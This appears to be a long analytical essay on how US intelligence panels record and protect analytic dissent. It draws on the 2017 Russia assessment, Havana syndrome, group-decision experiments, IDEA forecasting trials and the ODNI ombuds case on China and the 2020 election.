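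The dispute at the meeting was over a single finding in the draft, that Russia aimed to undermine faith in American democracy, denigrate Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump win. Everyone accepted high confidence for the first two aims. NSA analysts and a few others objected to high confidence for the third because it had few sources and no corroboration, and another interpretation was possible. The drafters therefore made it a separate judgement, which the CIA and the FBI held with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. The public version of January 2017 also reported this difference, whereas the 2002 public paper on Iraq had concealed who had doubts.

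Separating the judgement was a good solution, because readers could see exactly which one the NSA doubted. However, they could not see much else about the disagreement:

- The authors did not set out the alternative interpretation, and left out some credible reports suggesting that President Putin was more ambivalent about who won.
- The two heads of the CIA's Russia centre wrote to Brennan on 30 December that the judgement was weakly supported and unnecessary, and should come out. Readers saw only that the CIA had high confidence in it.
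- If any of the other doubters at the meeting worked for the CIA or the FBI, their doubts disappeared in the same way.

The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau could not dissent because they had not been invited to take part. The bureau had long dissented especially often. There was a case for leaving them out, since the classified reporting came from the CIA, the NSA and the FBI, and some of it was extremely sensitive. But more than 200 officials later received the most highly classified version, so it is hard to believe that a handful of additional analysts would have been too great a risk.

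With only three agencies involved, each also had a strong bargaining position. FBI leaders would take part only if the assessment included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. The CIA authors and several of their managers objected strongly. The agency heads settled on a two-page summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that the authors had not used the dossier to reach their conclusions. But the main text referred to the annex in support of the disputed judgement.

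The CIA reviewers thought the NSA's moderate confidence fitted the analytic standards better than the CIA's high confidence, because the judgement rested mainly on one secret report. One officer said of a key clause in that report that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers otherwise considered the assessment defensible and much of its analysis robust. The drafters told them they had not felt pressure to reach particular conclusions.

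The review had a similar weakness to the assessment it criticised. John Ratcliffe, whom President Trump had appointed to run the CIA, ordered it in May 2025, and the authors did not coordinate it with any other agency, so the NSA and the FBI could not record disagreement with the review's account of their part in the affair.

The CIA (2025) announced the release as a way to promote objectivity and transparency. Ratcliffe went further on social media, writing that Brennan, Clapper and the former FBI director James Comey had "manipulated intelligence". DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, replied that the reviewers had criticised the process but had not disputed the conclusion. DiResta, who had led a study of Russian social media activity for the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed to the large amount of evidence that emerged after January 2017, including posts by Russian trolls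 who consistently supported Trump and attacked Clinton. The Contrarian's *Revisiting the Russia “hoax” was never about finding the truth* called the release a distraction.

DiResta is right about what the reviewers found. But later evidence cannot show that high confidence was justified in December 2016, because analysts can be right and still overstate how much they know. Congress had already divided on this point in 2018. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee faulted the analysis of Putin's intentions, while the bipartisan Senate committee found that the difference over confidence was reasonable and openly debated.

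The argument is now part of a criminal investigation. Reuters' *Sources* (2026) reported in April that prosecutors had told Brennan he was a target and seemed to be focusing on his 2023 testimony to Congress about how the agencies wrote the assessment. His lawyer said the inquiry had no legal basis. By May, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing Reuters, investigators had questioned about a dozen current and former intelligence officers who had worked on the assessment. An analyst who joins a small drafting group on a political subject may now have to answer FBI questions about the draft almost ten years later.

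### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, American diplomats in Cuba began to report vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms. Officials in other countries later reported similar experiences. The US government calls these cases "anomalous health incidents". The intelligence agencies had to assess whether a foreign state was attacking Americans with an unidentified device.

The government divided the question of Havana Syndrome between two groups. One, a panel of scientists, doctors and engineers from inside and outside the government, received classified information and considered what could cause the symptoms. It did not have to say who, if anyone, was responsible. Lillis (2026), in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*, summarises the panel's 2022 finding that pulsed electromagnetic energy from an external source could "plausibly" have caused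 some of the incidents.

In 2022 the intelligence agencies reported in interim findings that no adversary was running a worldwide campaign, but they continued to investigate some of the cases. Their full assessment, released in March 2023, concluded that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" to be responsible. In a statement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases IC assessment on AHIs*, ODNI attributed this conclusion to "most" agencies, which at least showed readers that some did not share it.

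The panel and the agencies could both be right, although many readers took them to be contradicting each other. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a portable device could produce the symptoms. If it could, there is a 40 per cent chance that an adversary has built one, and if so a 40 per cent chance that it has used the device on American officials. The chance of an attack is then 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 11 per cent, which is "very unlikely" on ODNI's scale. Someone who quotes only one of the two judgements can make an attack sound probable or the device sound imaginary.

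In January 2025 ODNI released an updated assessment in which most participating agencies still considered foreign responsibility very unlikely. Two agencies had changed their positions, both with low confidence. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people who reported symptoms. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents.

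This is an unusually informative way to record a split. If ODNI had said only that two agencies disagreed, readers would probably have assumed that both believed an attack had occurred. By separating development from use, ODNI showed that one agreed with the majority on use, the question that mattered most to the patients. The public version did not name the two agencies or explain much of their reasoning.

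Two devices may have influenced them. Strobel and Nakashima report in *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret ‘Havana syndrome’ device in Norway* that a government scientist in Norway built a device that emitted microwave pulses and tested it on himself in 2024, hoping to prove it was harmless. He developed neurological symptoms. The US government also secretly bought a foreign-made device, with some Russian parts, that produces pulsed radio waves. The two agencies changed their judgements at about the time the government learned of these devices. People who knew about the Norwegian test said that it did not prove an attack, and one added that the effects differed from those in a "classic" case. The devices make the panel's mechanism more believable, but they are much weaker evidence that somebody used one on American officials.

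Critics in Congress rejected the assessments outright. In *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents*, an interim report, Crawford (2024), the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee, argued that the 2023 assessment "lacked analytic integrity". In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, in her last weeks as Director of National Intelligence, withdrew both the 2023 assessment and the 2025 update. An ODNI official told The Washington Times (2026) that she had kept her promise to review them by doing so. Lillis reports that ODNI's memo accused the drafters of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing alternative analysis and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. It also accused them of limiting intelligence collection to protect a conclusion that depended on an absence of evidence.

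The last accusation is serious if true, because a failure to find evidence means little if the search was inadequate. But the published accounts of the memo don't specify which searches the authors limited, and other officials had stressed a different problem, that doctors examined some patients long after their symptoms began. William Burns, the CIA director under President Biden, had at first expected to find that Russia was responsible but changed his mind during the investigation.

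By withdrawing the 2025 update, Gabbard also withdrew the record of the two agencies that had moved towards her critics' view. A correction or a new dissent would have preserved that record. The panel's report remained in force, according to *Much Awaited Memo from Tulsi Gabbard, But No New IC Assessment* (lenbermd, 2026), a newsletter by a campaigner who believes the patients have real brain injuries. The memo promised a new assessment but gave no date. The official position was now the panel's view that a mechanism was plausible, without the agencies' view that an attack was very unlikely. In July, according to *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), the Pentagon renamed its own investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team, a name that suggests directed energy was the cause.

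### One report or two

A dissent in a joint report has to respond to a specific part of that report. In 2016, the NSA and the CIA were responding to the same sentence about the same events, with the same definitions of "high" and "moderate", so a reader could see that they differed on one judgement and agreed on the others. The shared sentence also limited what the NSA could say. It could reject the confidence level, but it could hardly use a footnote to argue that the whole assessment addressed the wrong question.

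The best reason to commission a separate report is that its writers can begin from different assumptions and don't have to argue over the wording of somebody else's draft. Team B used this freedom to move the argument from Soviet weapons to Soviet intentions. But nobody then has to say where the two reports agree, or whether they even address the same question, so the reader has to work this out.

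The reader may also receive only one of the reports. While the CIA and the Energy Department were writing separately about the tubes, the CIA produced at least 15 reports, many of them only for senior policymakers. Congressional and intelligence officials with access to these reports told Barstow and colleagues that none disclosed Energy's dissent. CIA officials replied that they had explained it in briefings. Energy had put its objections in its own reports, so somebody who read only the CIA's would not have seen them, whereas a footnote appears in the same report as the judgement it disputes.

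Separate reports are most useful when the people who commission them don't know what answers they will get. In 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee gave social media data on the Russian campaign to several research teams without telling them who else was taking part. DiResta recalls that the two teams that completed reports reached very similar conclusions. They had much of the same data, so an error in it could have misled both, but neither team could copy the other or soften its findings to reach a compromise. If they had disagreed, the committee would have learned that the data supported more than one reading. Someone would still have had to compare the reports and list the differences.

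The four arrangements compare as follows:

| | Technical committee (JAEIC) | Rival team (Team B) | Selected drafting group (2017) | Expert panel (Havana syndrome) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Specialists from several agencies | Outsiders picked by critics of the estimates | CIA, FBI and NSA, with ODNI | Scientists, doctors and engineers |
| Evidence | Agencies' technical intelligence | Same as Team A, but seen only once | Uneven until the only meeting | Classified and medical information |
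| Drafting | Committee | Each team alone | CIA | Panel alone; agencies write their own assessment |
| Where readers find disagreement | Committee's paper or the later estimate | By comparing two reports | Confidence levels in one text | Agency positions in the assessment, not the panel's report |
| Typical failure | No paper before the decision | Choice of members predicts the answer | Likely dissenters are absent | Readers take "plausible" for "probable" |

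## Procedures for a small panel and the experiments behind them

A small panel can make disagreement easier to record by collecting every member's estimate before anyone writes a draft. Researchers have tested much of such a procedure, called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Members study a question, give a private estimate, discuss each other's estimates and reasons, and then give a second private estimate. An organiser combines the second estimates. IDEA has no rule for when a disagreement should be printed or who should write it up. The rules suggested below for those steps draw partly on older intelligence practice, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

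### What groups fail to mention

The case for writing things down first rests largely on an experiment with psychology students. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight points in his favour and the other two had four each, so a group that knew all the facts should have picked A.

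In some groups every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. No two members had the same good points, so together the group still had all eight. The researchers warned everybody that other members might know different things. Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 per cent chose A, compared with only 18 per cent of the 38 groups whose members had read different good points.

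Discussion did not correct the problem. In the version where most facts each member saw favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent after it. Afterwards, the students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had known already, but hardly any more of his bad points.

Across all versions, 25 groups began with three members against one, and none chose the lone member's candidate. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered evidence had at least two members who preferred A from the start. So a single dissenter, even when right, probably can't count on persuading the group through discussion, which is a good reason to give the dissenter space in the final paper.

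Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups again talked more about what everybody knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

The experiments in *Beyond group level* suggest that almost half of groups would fail on such problems even if all the information were shared, because members cling to their first preferences. IDEA could add to this problem, since having people write down an early estimate might make them reluctant to change it. A panel can reduce the risk by asking for evidence before numbers.

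### One assessment from question to review

Suppose seven analysts from different agencies have to assess the submarine-detecting sensor from the earlier sections. They begin with a question that somebody can later answer yes or no, such as "Before 1 January 2032, will the country's navy have used the sensor on at least two ships in regular service to track a submerged submarine?" Asking whether the country will field the sensor within five years would be too loose, because in 2031 the analysts could still disagree about whether one trial ship counts.

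*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, gives clear operational meaning as the first requirement for structured expert judgement. Meeting this requirement takes a lot of work. Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran a workshop, described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, on whether the government would lead the project that first builds an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. To test for "tenfold", some research teams would work for ten weeks without recent AI and others for one week with the new system, and judges would compare the results without knowing which was which. If nobody ran the test, a panel of experts would decide. Even with a handout of definitions, several participants at first misread one of the questions.

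The official who will use the answer should help write the question, because a planner, for example, may care about ten ships but not two. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends this practice for forecasting programmes in general.

Each member then lists the evidence they think the others lack, before giving any number. This step is a suggestion based on the student experiments and is not part of IDEA. The Energy Department's analyst lists the vibration problem, and the Navy's analyst lists an informant's report about a shipyard.

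The private first estimates follow the IDEA protocol. Each member gives a lowest plausible figure, then a highest, and then a best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the other two.

A facilitator now circulates all the estimates, reasons and lists of evidence without names. Ideally all seven members have clearance for everything. A member who can't show the others a secret report can at least tell them that it exists and how far it moved the estimate, though nobody can then check the reasoning. *Using Knowledge Management to Improve the Effectiveness of Data Fusion Centers* describes a session where analysts from several agencies shared what they knew. They did not fully manage to assess how likely several threats in their region were, but the session brought out data that some of them had never seen.

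The facilitator starts the discussion with the evidence that only one member had. This step is another addition to IDEA. The members clear up misunderstandings and test each other's reasons, but they don't have to agree. They then make their second estimates, which are strictly anonymous under IDEA so that nobody has to defy a senior colleague in public.

The invented results are:

| Member from | First estimate (%) | Second estimate (%) |
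| --- | --- | --- |
| Navy intelligence | 75 | 70 |
| CIA | 70 | 65 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 70 | 60 |
| NSA | 65 | 65 |
| Air Force intelligence | 60 | 60 |
| State Department | 60 | 40 |
| Energy Department | 20 | 15 |

The median of the second estimates is 60 per cent, so the main text describes fielding as "likely". (The mean, 54 per cent, would have made it "roughly even chance".) The estimates from the State and Energy members fall outside the "likely" band, so each of them is entitled to a dissent entry under the rule suggested here.

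Each dissenter writes his or her own entry, following the old custom of the footnote. They should write separately unless their reasons are the same. State's might be:

> The member from the State Department puts the chance at 40 per cent. This estimate relies on the Energy member's account of the vibration problem, which the State member cannot check. The State member also gives the shipyard report less weight than the panel does, because it comes from one informant. A second source for that report would raise the estimate to about 55 per cent.

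This shows that the two dissents are not independent on the physics, and that State also has a separate reason for dissenting.

Finally, the paper sets a date for review and names the people who will settle the answer if the evidence is unclear. The forecasting tournaments described below scored estimates with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question with estimate *p*, and outcome *o* equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is

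> B = 2(p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If the country fields the sensor in time, the panel scores 0.32 and Energy's member scores 1.45. If it doesn't, the panel scores 0.72 and Energy's member scores 0.05.

One result can't show who is the better forecaster, and Hanea and colleagues compared only people who had answered at least 20 questions. A panel that made four five-year forecasts a year would have its twentieth result after about ten years, by which time most members would have moved on. The panel would therefore benefit from adding related questions with earlier dates, such as whether the sensor will go to sea for a trial by the end of 2027. Scoring the dissents alongside the main judgement is a suggestion, but it requires little more than keeping the numbers.

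### What should trigger a dissent entry

The simplest trigger is a request from any member. It fits the existing American right to dissent and catches objections that would not show up in any number, such as that the panel is asking the wrong question. But it depends on somebody speaking up, and analysts often decide that doing so is not worth the trouble.

A panel can record dissent whenever a member's estimate falls in a different probability band from the panel's, so that nobody has to volunteer a dissent. If the panel's figure is "likely" and a member's is "unlikely", the paper carries an entry. However, members at 79 and 81 per cent are in different bands although they practically agree, while members at 56 and 79 are in the same one. A panel could instead require that a member's odds differ from the panel's by a factor of at least two. That would ignore the difference between 79 and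 81 but catch the one between 56 and 79, where the odds differ by a factor of about three. The bands are easier to explain to readers, who see the same words in the text. Either rule is defensible if the panel chooses it before the estimates come in.

Automatic triggers also produce false alarms. If each of seven members has a 15 per cent chance of giving an estimate in a different band through imprecision alone, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.85⁷, or 68 per cent. A member should therefore be free to leave the entry blank. The paper would still print the range of estimates, so pressuring a member to withdraw an entry could not hide the estimate.

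Neither numerical rule detects when people agree for incompatible reasons, as the CIA and the Department of Energy did about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002. Suppose one panel member gives the country a 90 per cent chance of solving the vibration problem and, if it does, a 67 per cent chance of getting the sensor onto ships in time. A second member puts the same chances at 67 and 90 per cent. Both therefore estimate about a 60 per cent chance that the sensor will be on ships in time. If a sea trial then shows that the vibration problem is solved, the first member's estimate rises to 67 per cent and the second's to 90.

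A disputed key assumption would be a useful trigger, but somebody has to decide which assumptions are key. An assumption could count as key if dropping it would move a member's estimate into another band. The facilitator can use the second questionnaire to ask each member to name one such assumption, then look for conflicts. This takes more judgement than comparing numbers, so it seems best as an addition to the other two triggers. A request should always be enough on its own.

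### Whose view it is and who may change it

IDEA requires members who can change their minds. An analyst who arrives with an agency's approved position can't honestly give a second estimate, because only the agency could revise the first. Members should therefore speak for themselves. The paper can attribute a view to "the member from the Energy Department" and state that it is not the department's, while agency heads keep their right to dissent when they review the text. Some readers will still mistake the member's view for the agency's. The arrangement also doesn't satisfy the legal duty for NIEs, which covers the views of agencies.

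Members from different agencies may also never have worked together. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that when all members had the same clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the right suspect. When important clues were divided among members, groups in which at least two members already knew each other did best. A panel that stays together for several assessments may therefore share evidence better than one that meets once.

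Names should probably stay out of the discussion of estimates. Participants in the AI workshop saw each other's forecasts under pseudonyms, but pseudonyms protect people less in a panel of seven specialists, where everybody can guess who wrote about vibration. In the published entry, the reader needs to know the dissenter's agency and field, but not necessarily the person's name. The old footnotes named intelligence chiefs, who had more protection than a working analyst. The National Intelligence Council could keep the name on file for the review. This, too, is a suggestion, not part of a published method.

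The chair should be able to shorten an entry, remove material too secret for its readers and ask for a correction where the entry misdescribes the main text, but not change the dissenter's estimate or reasons. If the panel alters the main text after a member has written an entry, the member needs a chance to respond to the new wording. It also helps if the person running the discussion gives no estimate. The AI workshop used an outside facilitator from the RAND Corporation.

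### When nobody disagrees

If all seven members end up in the same band, the chair may want to appoint someone to argue the other side. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that decisions were better when a devil's advocate attacked a proposed plan than when an expert's advice went unchallenged. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise past research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans built on opposite assumptions.

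Devil's advocacy can also help when information is scattered across a group. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The paper warns that the benefit may shrink when groups need it most, because the evidence is scattered in a more misleading way.

An appointed critic still stimulates a group's thinking less than a sincere one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions. People presumably find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know the speaker is playing a role. A panel should therefore look for a member who doubts the judgement before it assigns anyone to argue against it. If it does assign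 someone, it should record that person's arguments in the analysis of alternatives, not in a dissent entry.

### Trials of IDEA and the intelligence tournaments

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, recruited 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef and randomly assigned them to eight groups. They asked 14 questions about quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as the density of a destructive starfish on one reef. In the first round, the average of a group's answers was usually more accurate than a typical member's. The median error score was 0.032 for groups and 0.042 for individuals.

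After the discussion, 44 of the 58 people who stayed to the end changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. The groups gained less. Six of the eight groups improved, mostly by a little, and when a group's combined estimate changed, it became more accurate only about half the time. Participants' ranges improved more noticeably. They were supposed to contain the true answer 80 per cent of the time, and the typical group's ranges did so 69 per cent of the time before the discussion and 77 per cent after it.

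The trial also supports keeping the panel small. Pooling all 58 people gave results no better than the average group of five to nine. The trial gives less support to weighing a dissent by the dissenter's credentials. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy to any important degree, and peers had not recommended the most accurate people. A panel is safer judging a dissent by the reasons in the entry, and eventually by the member's record, than by the length of the member's career.

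The larger test took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, started in 2011. Five university teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, also found that structured discussion between forecasters improved their accuracy. Hanea and colleagues ran the IDEA groups, which typically had ten members. Over four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013.

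Most participants who changed their minds after discussion moved towards what happened, and those who commented more tended to score better. However, no control group made a second estimate without discussing the first, so some of the gain may have come from thinking twice. Keener participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the method did well against a simple average of opinions and a prediction market.

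Participants became more confident after discussion, but Hanea and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a person's confidence, measured by how narrow their ranges were, and how well that person forecast. A dissenter should therefore not get extra weight for sounding very sure. Past accuracy looked somewhat more useful, since groups made up of the previous year's best forecasters performed better than the others each year, although the difference was not statistically significant.

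The tournaments have had little effect on how agencies write assessments. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the failure of earlier attempts largely to internal politics. It proposes that ODNI start a new crowd-forecasting programme with a federally funded research centre to supplement ordinary analysis. Agencies would submit forecasts side by side, and officials could see where they disagreed and why. The Federation suggests that this might bring out concerns that people hesitate to raise in front of their superiors. The programme would suit dissent well because each agency would make its forecast before anyone negotiated a common text. But a crowd's forecast without reasons would be no better than a bare "not X" footnote, so the forecasts would need written explanations as well.

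### Eleven people and a long-range question

The AI workshop resembles an intelligence panel more closely than the reef trial does. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts, among them people who had worked for the CIA, the Defense Department and an Energy Department laboratory, met online for three hours. They had to assume that someone in the United States would build the research-accelerating system by the end of 2035, and estimate the chance that a government-led project would do it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model.

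The participants gave private forecasts, saw the others' forecasts and reasons, and studied data on 35 past American innovations. In these data, the government had led 78 per cent of very large projects but only 23 per cent of earlier AI developments, so the choice of comparison mattered a lot. The participants then discussed the question and made new forecasts.

The final average was 34 per cent, with the forecasters at 28 and the policy experts at 40. The average 90 per cent range ran from 11 to 61. Although every participant revised something, the first forecasts explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the final ones, and the ranges were slightly wider by the end. Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the uncertainty is hard to resolve. That is plausible, but three hours is also a short time to change an expert's mind, and people may have stuck to their first numbers, as the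 students did.

Despite the lack of convergence, IDEA served the purpose of recording dissent, because it left a record of who thought what and why. The band trigger would not have produced an entry for the difference between the two professions, because 28 and 40 per cent are both "unlikely" on ODNI's scale. A panel that mixes types of expertise should probably report each type's average as well.

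### Checking whether a paper meets the standards

Someone outside the panel should check that it has reported its disagreements properly. ODNI already has evaluators who rate finished papers against the analytic standards in Directive 203, but their ratings are useful only if different evaluators give similar ones.

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, gave a version of ODNI's rating scale to 41 postgraduates, who used it on 27 reports about invented intelligence problems. Reliability was 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement between raters. A second group, of 36 postgraduates, practised together for 45 minutes before rating and reached 0.61 on the reports that three people had rated. There were only ten such reports, and the confidence interval ran from below zero to 0.89, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

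A larger experiment gave firmer numbers. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trained 15 raters for two hours and had every one of them score the same 64 reports. A single rater's reliability was 0.37. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for the average of *k* raters is

> R = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

This gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the 0.61 and 0.90 that the researchers measured. They recommend at least three raters. ODNI's practice roughly meets this recommendation, since two evaluators discuss a paper and a third checks the result.

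Both studies left out the standard that covers significant differences between analysts, because it also covers changes in judgement since earlier papers and the raters had no earlier papers to compare. Nobody has therefore shown that evaluators can agree on whether a paper reports a disagreement adequately. A checklist for dissent entries, with items such as "gives a probability" and "names evidence that would change it", would probably be easier to score consistently than the directive's general wording.

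### From students and one-year forecasts to secret programmes

The student experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong in a group than of how often it does. Stasser and Titus distributed the facts so that sharing them would reverse the answer, and nobody knows how often the evidence on a foreign weapon is distributed that way. They also took back the written descriptions before the discussion, so students had to argue from memory. Analysts can keep their documents in front of them, which should help. But the students had no reason to hide anything, while an intelligence agency may withhold a report to protect a source or its own standing. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold in groups whose members seek status or guard information.

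The IDEA trials are better evidence of how small groups work, since many participants had relevant expertise and the questions had real answers. But most of those answers were known within a year. For forecasts over decades, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* could cite only two studies in favour of Delphi, the older method IDEA is based on, and one study of expert forecasters, which dealt with slowly changing variables. A new weapon or AI system may depend on a single breakthrough, so a good record on elections and ceasefires is weak evidence of skill in predicting it. Researchers have used IDEA on emerging technology, for example in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, but there the participants scored issues by how much attention they deserved, and such scores can't turn out right or wrong the way a dated forecast can.

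These gaps are a reason to make modest claims, but not to prefer the usual way of coordinating a paper, which has even less experimental support. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession's standards of good practice are only loosely grounded in research on judgement, and that some may make analysis worse. The agencies could test the procedure on classified questions that will resolve within a year or two, by having some panels follow it and others negotiate a draft in the ordinary way. Both kinds of panel would need to record private estimates at the start so that the agencies could tell how much disagreement the ordinary process had removed.

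## Political pressure on dissenting analysts and selective use of dissents

Private estimates and printed dissents are useful only if analysts dare to give them and officials quote them fairly. A manager can press an analyst to drop an objection before publication, so that readers see an agreement that does not exist. If the objection is published, an official who likes it can quote it as if it were the main finding. The American safeguards deal almost entirely with the suppression of dissent.

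### The ombuds and the law

Analysts who think somebody has distorted their work for political reasons can complain to an analytic ombuds at ODNI. The role comes from the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also created the Director of National Intelligence. Zulauf (2021), who held the post from 2018 to 2021, describes the Act's three relevant sections in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*. The Director must ensure that the agencies conduct alternative analysis (section 1017) and that finished papers are objective and independent of political considerations (section 1019). Section 1020 provides for the ombuds but covers only analysts who work within ODNI, according to its text in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*.

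ODNI's Directive 203 extended the ombuds service to the other agencies. An analyst at the Energy Department, for instance, must first exhaust the department's own complaint procedure, but can go to the ODNI ombuds earlier if the department seems unlikely to keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds must also keep it confidential unless it involves significant misconduct or a violation of law or ethics. The worst cases of political pressure are the most likely to involve misconduct, so analysts with the most serious complaints have the least assurance of confidentiality.

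The ombuds must be a senior executive with no other job at ODNI. The ombuds works independently but reports to the deputy director for mission integration. According to Griffin, that deputy's responsibilities have included the National Intelligence Council. An analyst who objects to the council's editing may therefore have to complain to someone whose superior oversees the council.

Congress added training and reporting duties in December 2022 and amended them in December 2025. Agencies must teach analysts every year how to report politicisation. By 1 February each year the Director must tell several congressional committees how many complaints the ombuds offices received, what they were about and which papers they concerned. A cluster of complaints about one paper would be informative, but a low total could mean either that analysts have little to complain about or that they are afraid to.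 These duties expire in December 2027.

The ombuds can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry. There is a lot that neither the ombuds nor the reporting duties can compel:

- An agency does not have to print a dissent, or restore a passage that managers cut, because the ombuds recommends it.
- The ombuds cannot reverse a bad posting, a poor evaluation or a dismissal.
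- Officials who have left are out of reach. Zulauf did not interview a former acting Director whose editing was in dispute.
- The analytic standards apply to intelligence work. A president can quote a dissent in a speech without mentioning the main judgement.
- No agency has to take part in a joint assessment.

### China and the 2020 election

The ombuds's hardest case concerned foreign efforts to affect the 2020 presidential election. The agencies delivered a classified assessment on 7 January 2021 and released its judgements that March in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021). They defined election *influence* as overt or covert efforts by a foreign government to affect an election, directly or indirectly, and election *interference* as the part of influence aimed at technical aspects, such as voter registration and ballot counting.

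Christopher Porter, the National Intelligence Officer for Cyber, disagreed with the judgement on China. One sentence in the key judgements gave his position, and a box headed "Minority View" gave his reasons.

| | Main judgement | Minority view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interference | China did not attempt it | Agrees |
| Influence | China considered efforts to change the outcome but did not deploy them | China took at least some steps to undermine Trump's chances, mainly through social media, official statements and official media |
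| Beijing's preference | Neither outcome was worth the risk of getting caught | Indications that Beijing preferred Trump's defeat deserve more weight |
| Confidence | High | Moderate |

The two sides were closer than they appear in the table, because they were partly answering different questions. The main judgement concerned efforts "intended to change the outcome". Porter asked whether China had done anything that met the wider definition of influence. If a Chinese official criticised Trump in the hope of taking a few votes from him, without expecting to change the result, Porter could be right and the main judgement could still be literally true. But they also disagreed about motive. The majority thought Chinese state media were attacking American policy, much as they always had, while Porter thought some of the criticism was about the election and had increased over the summer.

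This was a good dissent by most standards. Porter identified the judgement he rejected, accepted the one on interference and explained which evidence he weighed differently, though he did not say what would change his mind. Unusually, he was dissenting from one of the main findings of an assessment the council had prepared under his auspices.

John Ratcliffe, then the Director of National Intelligence, complained in a memo quoted by The Washington Times (2021) that the box would mislead readers into thinking Porter was the only analyst who held the minority view. Zulauf's interviews had shown that other analysts held it too.

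Porter had first put his view on record before the election. *What Do the Election Security Documents Say About Chinese Interference*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 30-page email exchange in which he and the director for election threat analysis tried to agree on wording with CIA and FBI analysts. When that failed, the two offered to publish a separate memo to avoid delaying everyone else. They called it an "alternative analysis", but they believed what it said, so it was a dissent. Mint's *Who is Christopher Porter*, citing The New York Times, dates one of his memos to 16 October 2020 and gives its confidence as low to medium. By January his confidence had risen to moderate, and the published box does not explain why.

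### What the ombuds found

In a report that ODNI (2021) sent to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Zulauf faulted both camps. While Porter and a colleague were drafting the October memo, CIA managers pressed National Intelligence Officers to withdraw their support for it. Some of those officers were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. Some China analysts also seemed reluctant to have their work brought forward, because they disagreed with the administration's policies and did not want to help advance them. Zulauf considered this a breach of the standard on political independence.

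Pressure also came from above. Richard Grenell, the acting Director in early 2020, held up a council memo on election threats for weeks, and the edits to it looked politically motivated to Zulauf. Grenell's successor, Ratcliffe, insisted on adding material about China to an August assessment although he knew that analysts disagreed. He told Zulauf he did so because of the intelligence he had seen. Bloomberg News' *Trump Spy Chief Stirs Dispute Over China Election-Meddling Views* (2020) reported that in December Ratcliffe was considering withholding his certification of the final report because he wanted China to feature more prominently.

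Some CIA managers opposed the dissent, while an official at the top of the intelligence community supported the same dissent. Neither fact is evidence about China. A sincere, well-argued dissent can also suit the President, and managers who try to suppress it for that reason are themselves letting politics decide.

Some of the trouble came from inconsistent terminology. The council had issued a lexicon for Russian influence efforts in 2017 but had no equivalent for China, so the two groups of analysts used "influence" and "interference" differently. Policymakers noticed that analysts described similar activities with different words and different confidence levels, and asked hard questions. Analysts who did not know about those questions could easily mistake the resulting edits for political ones.

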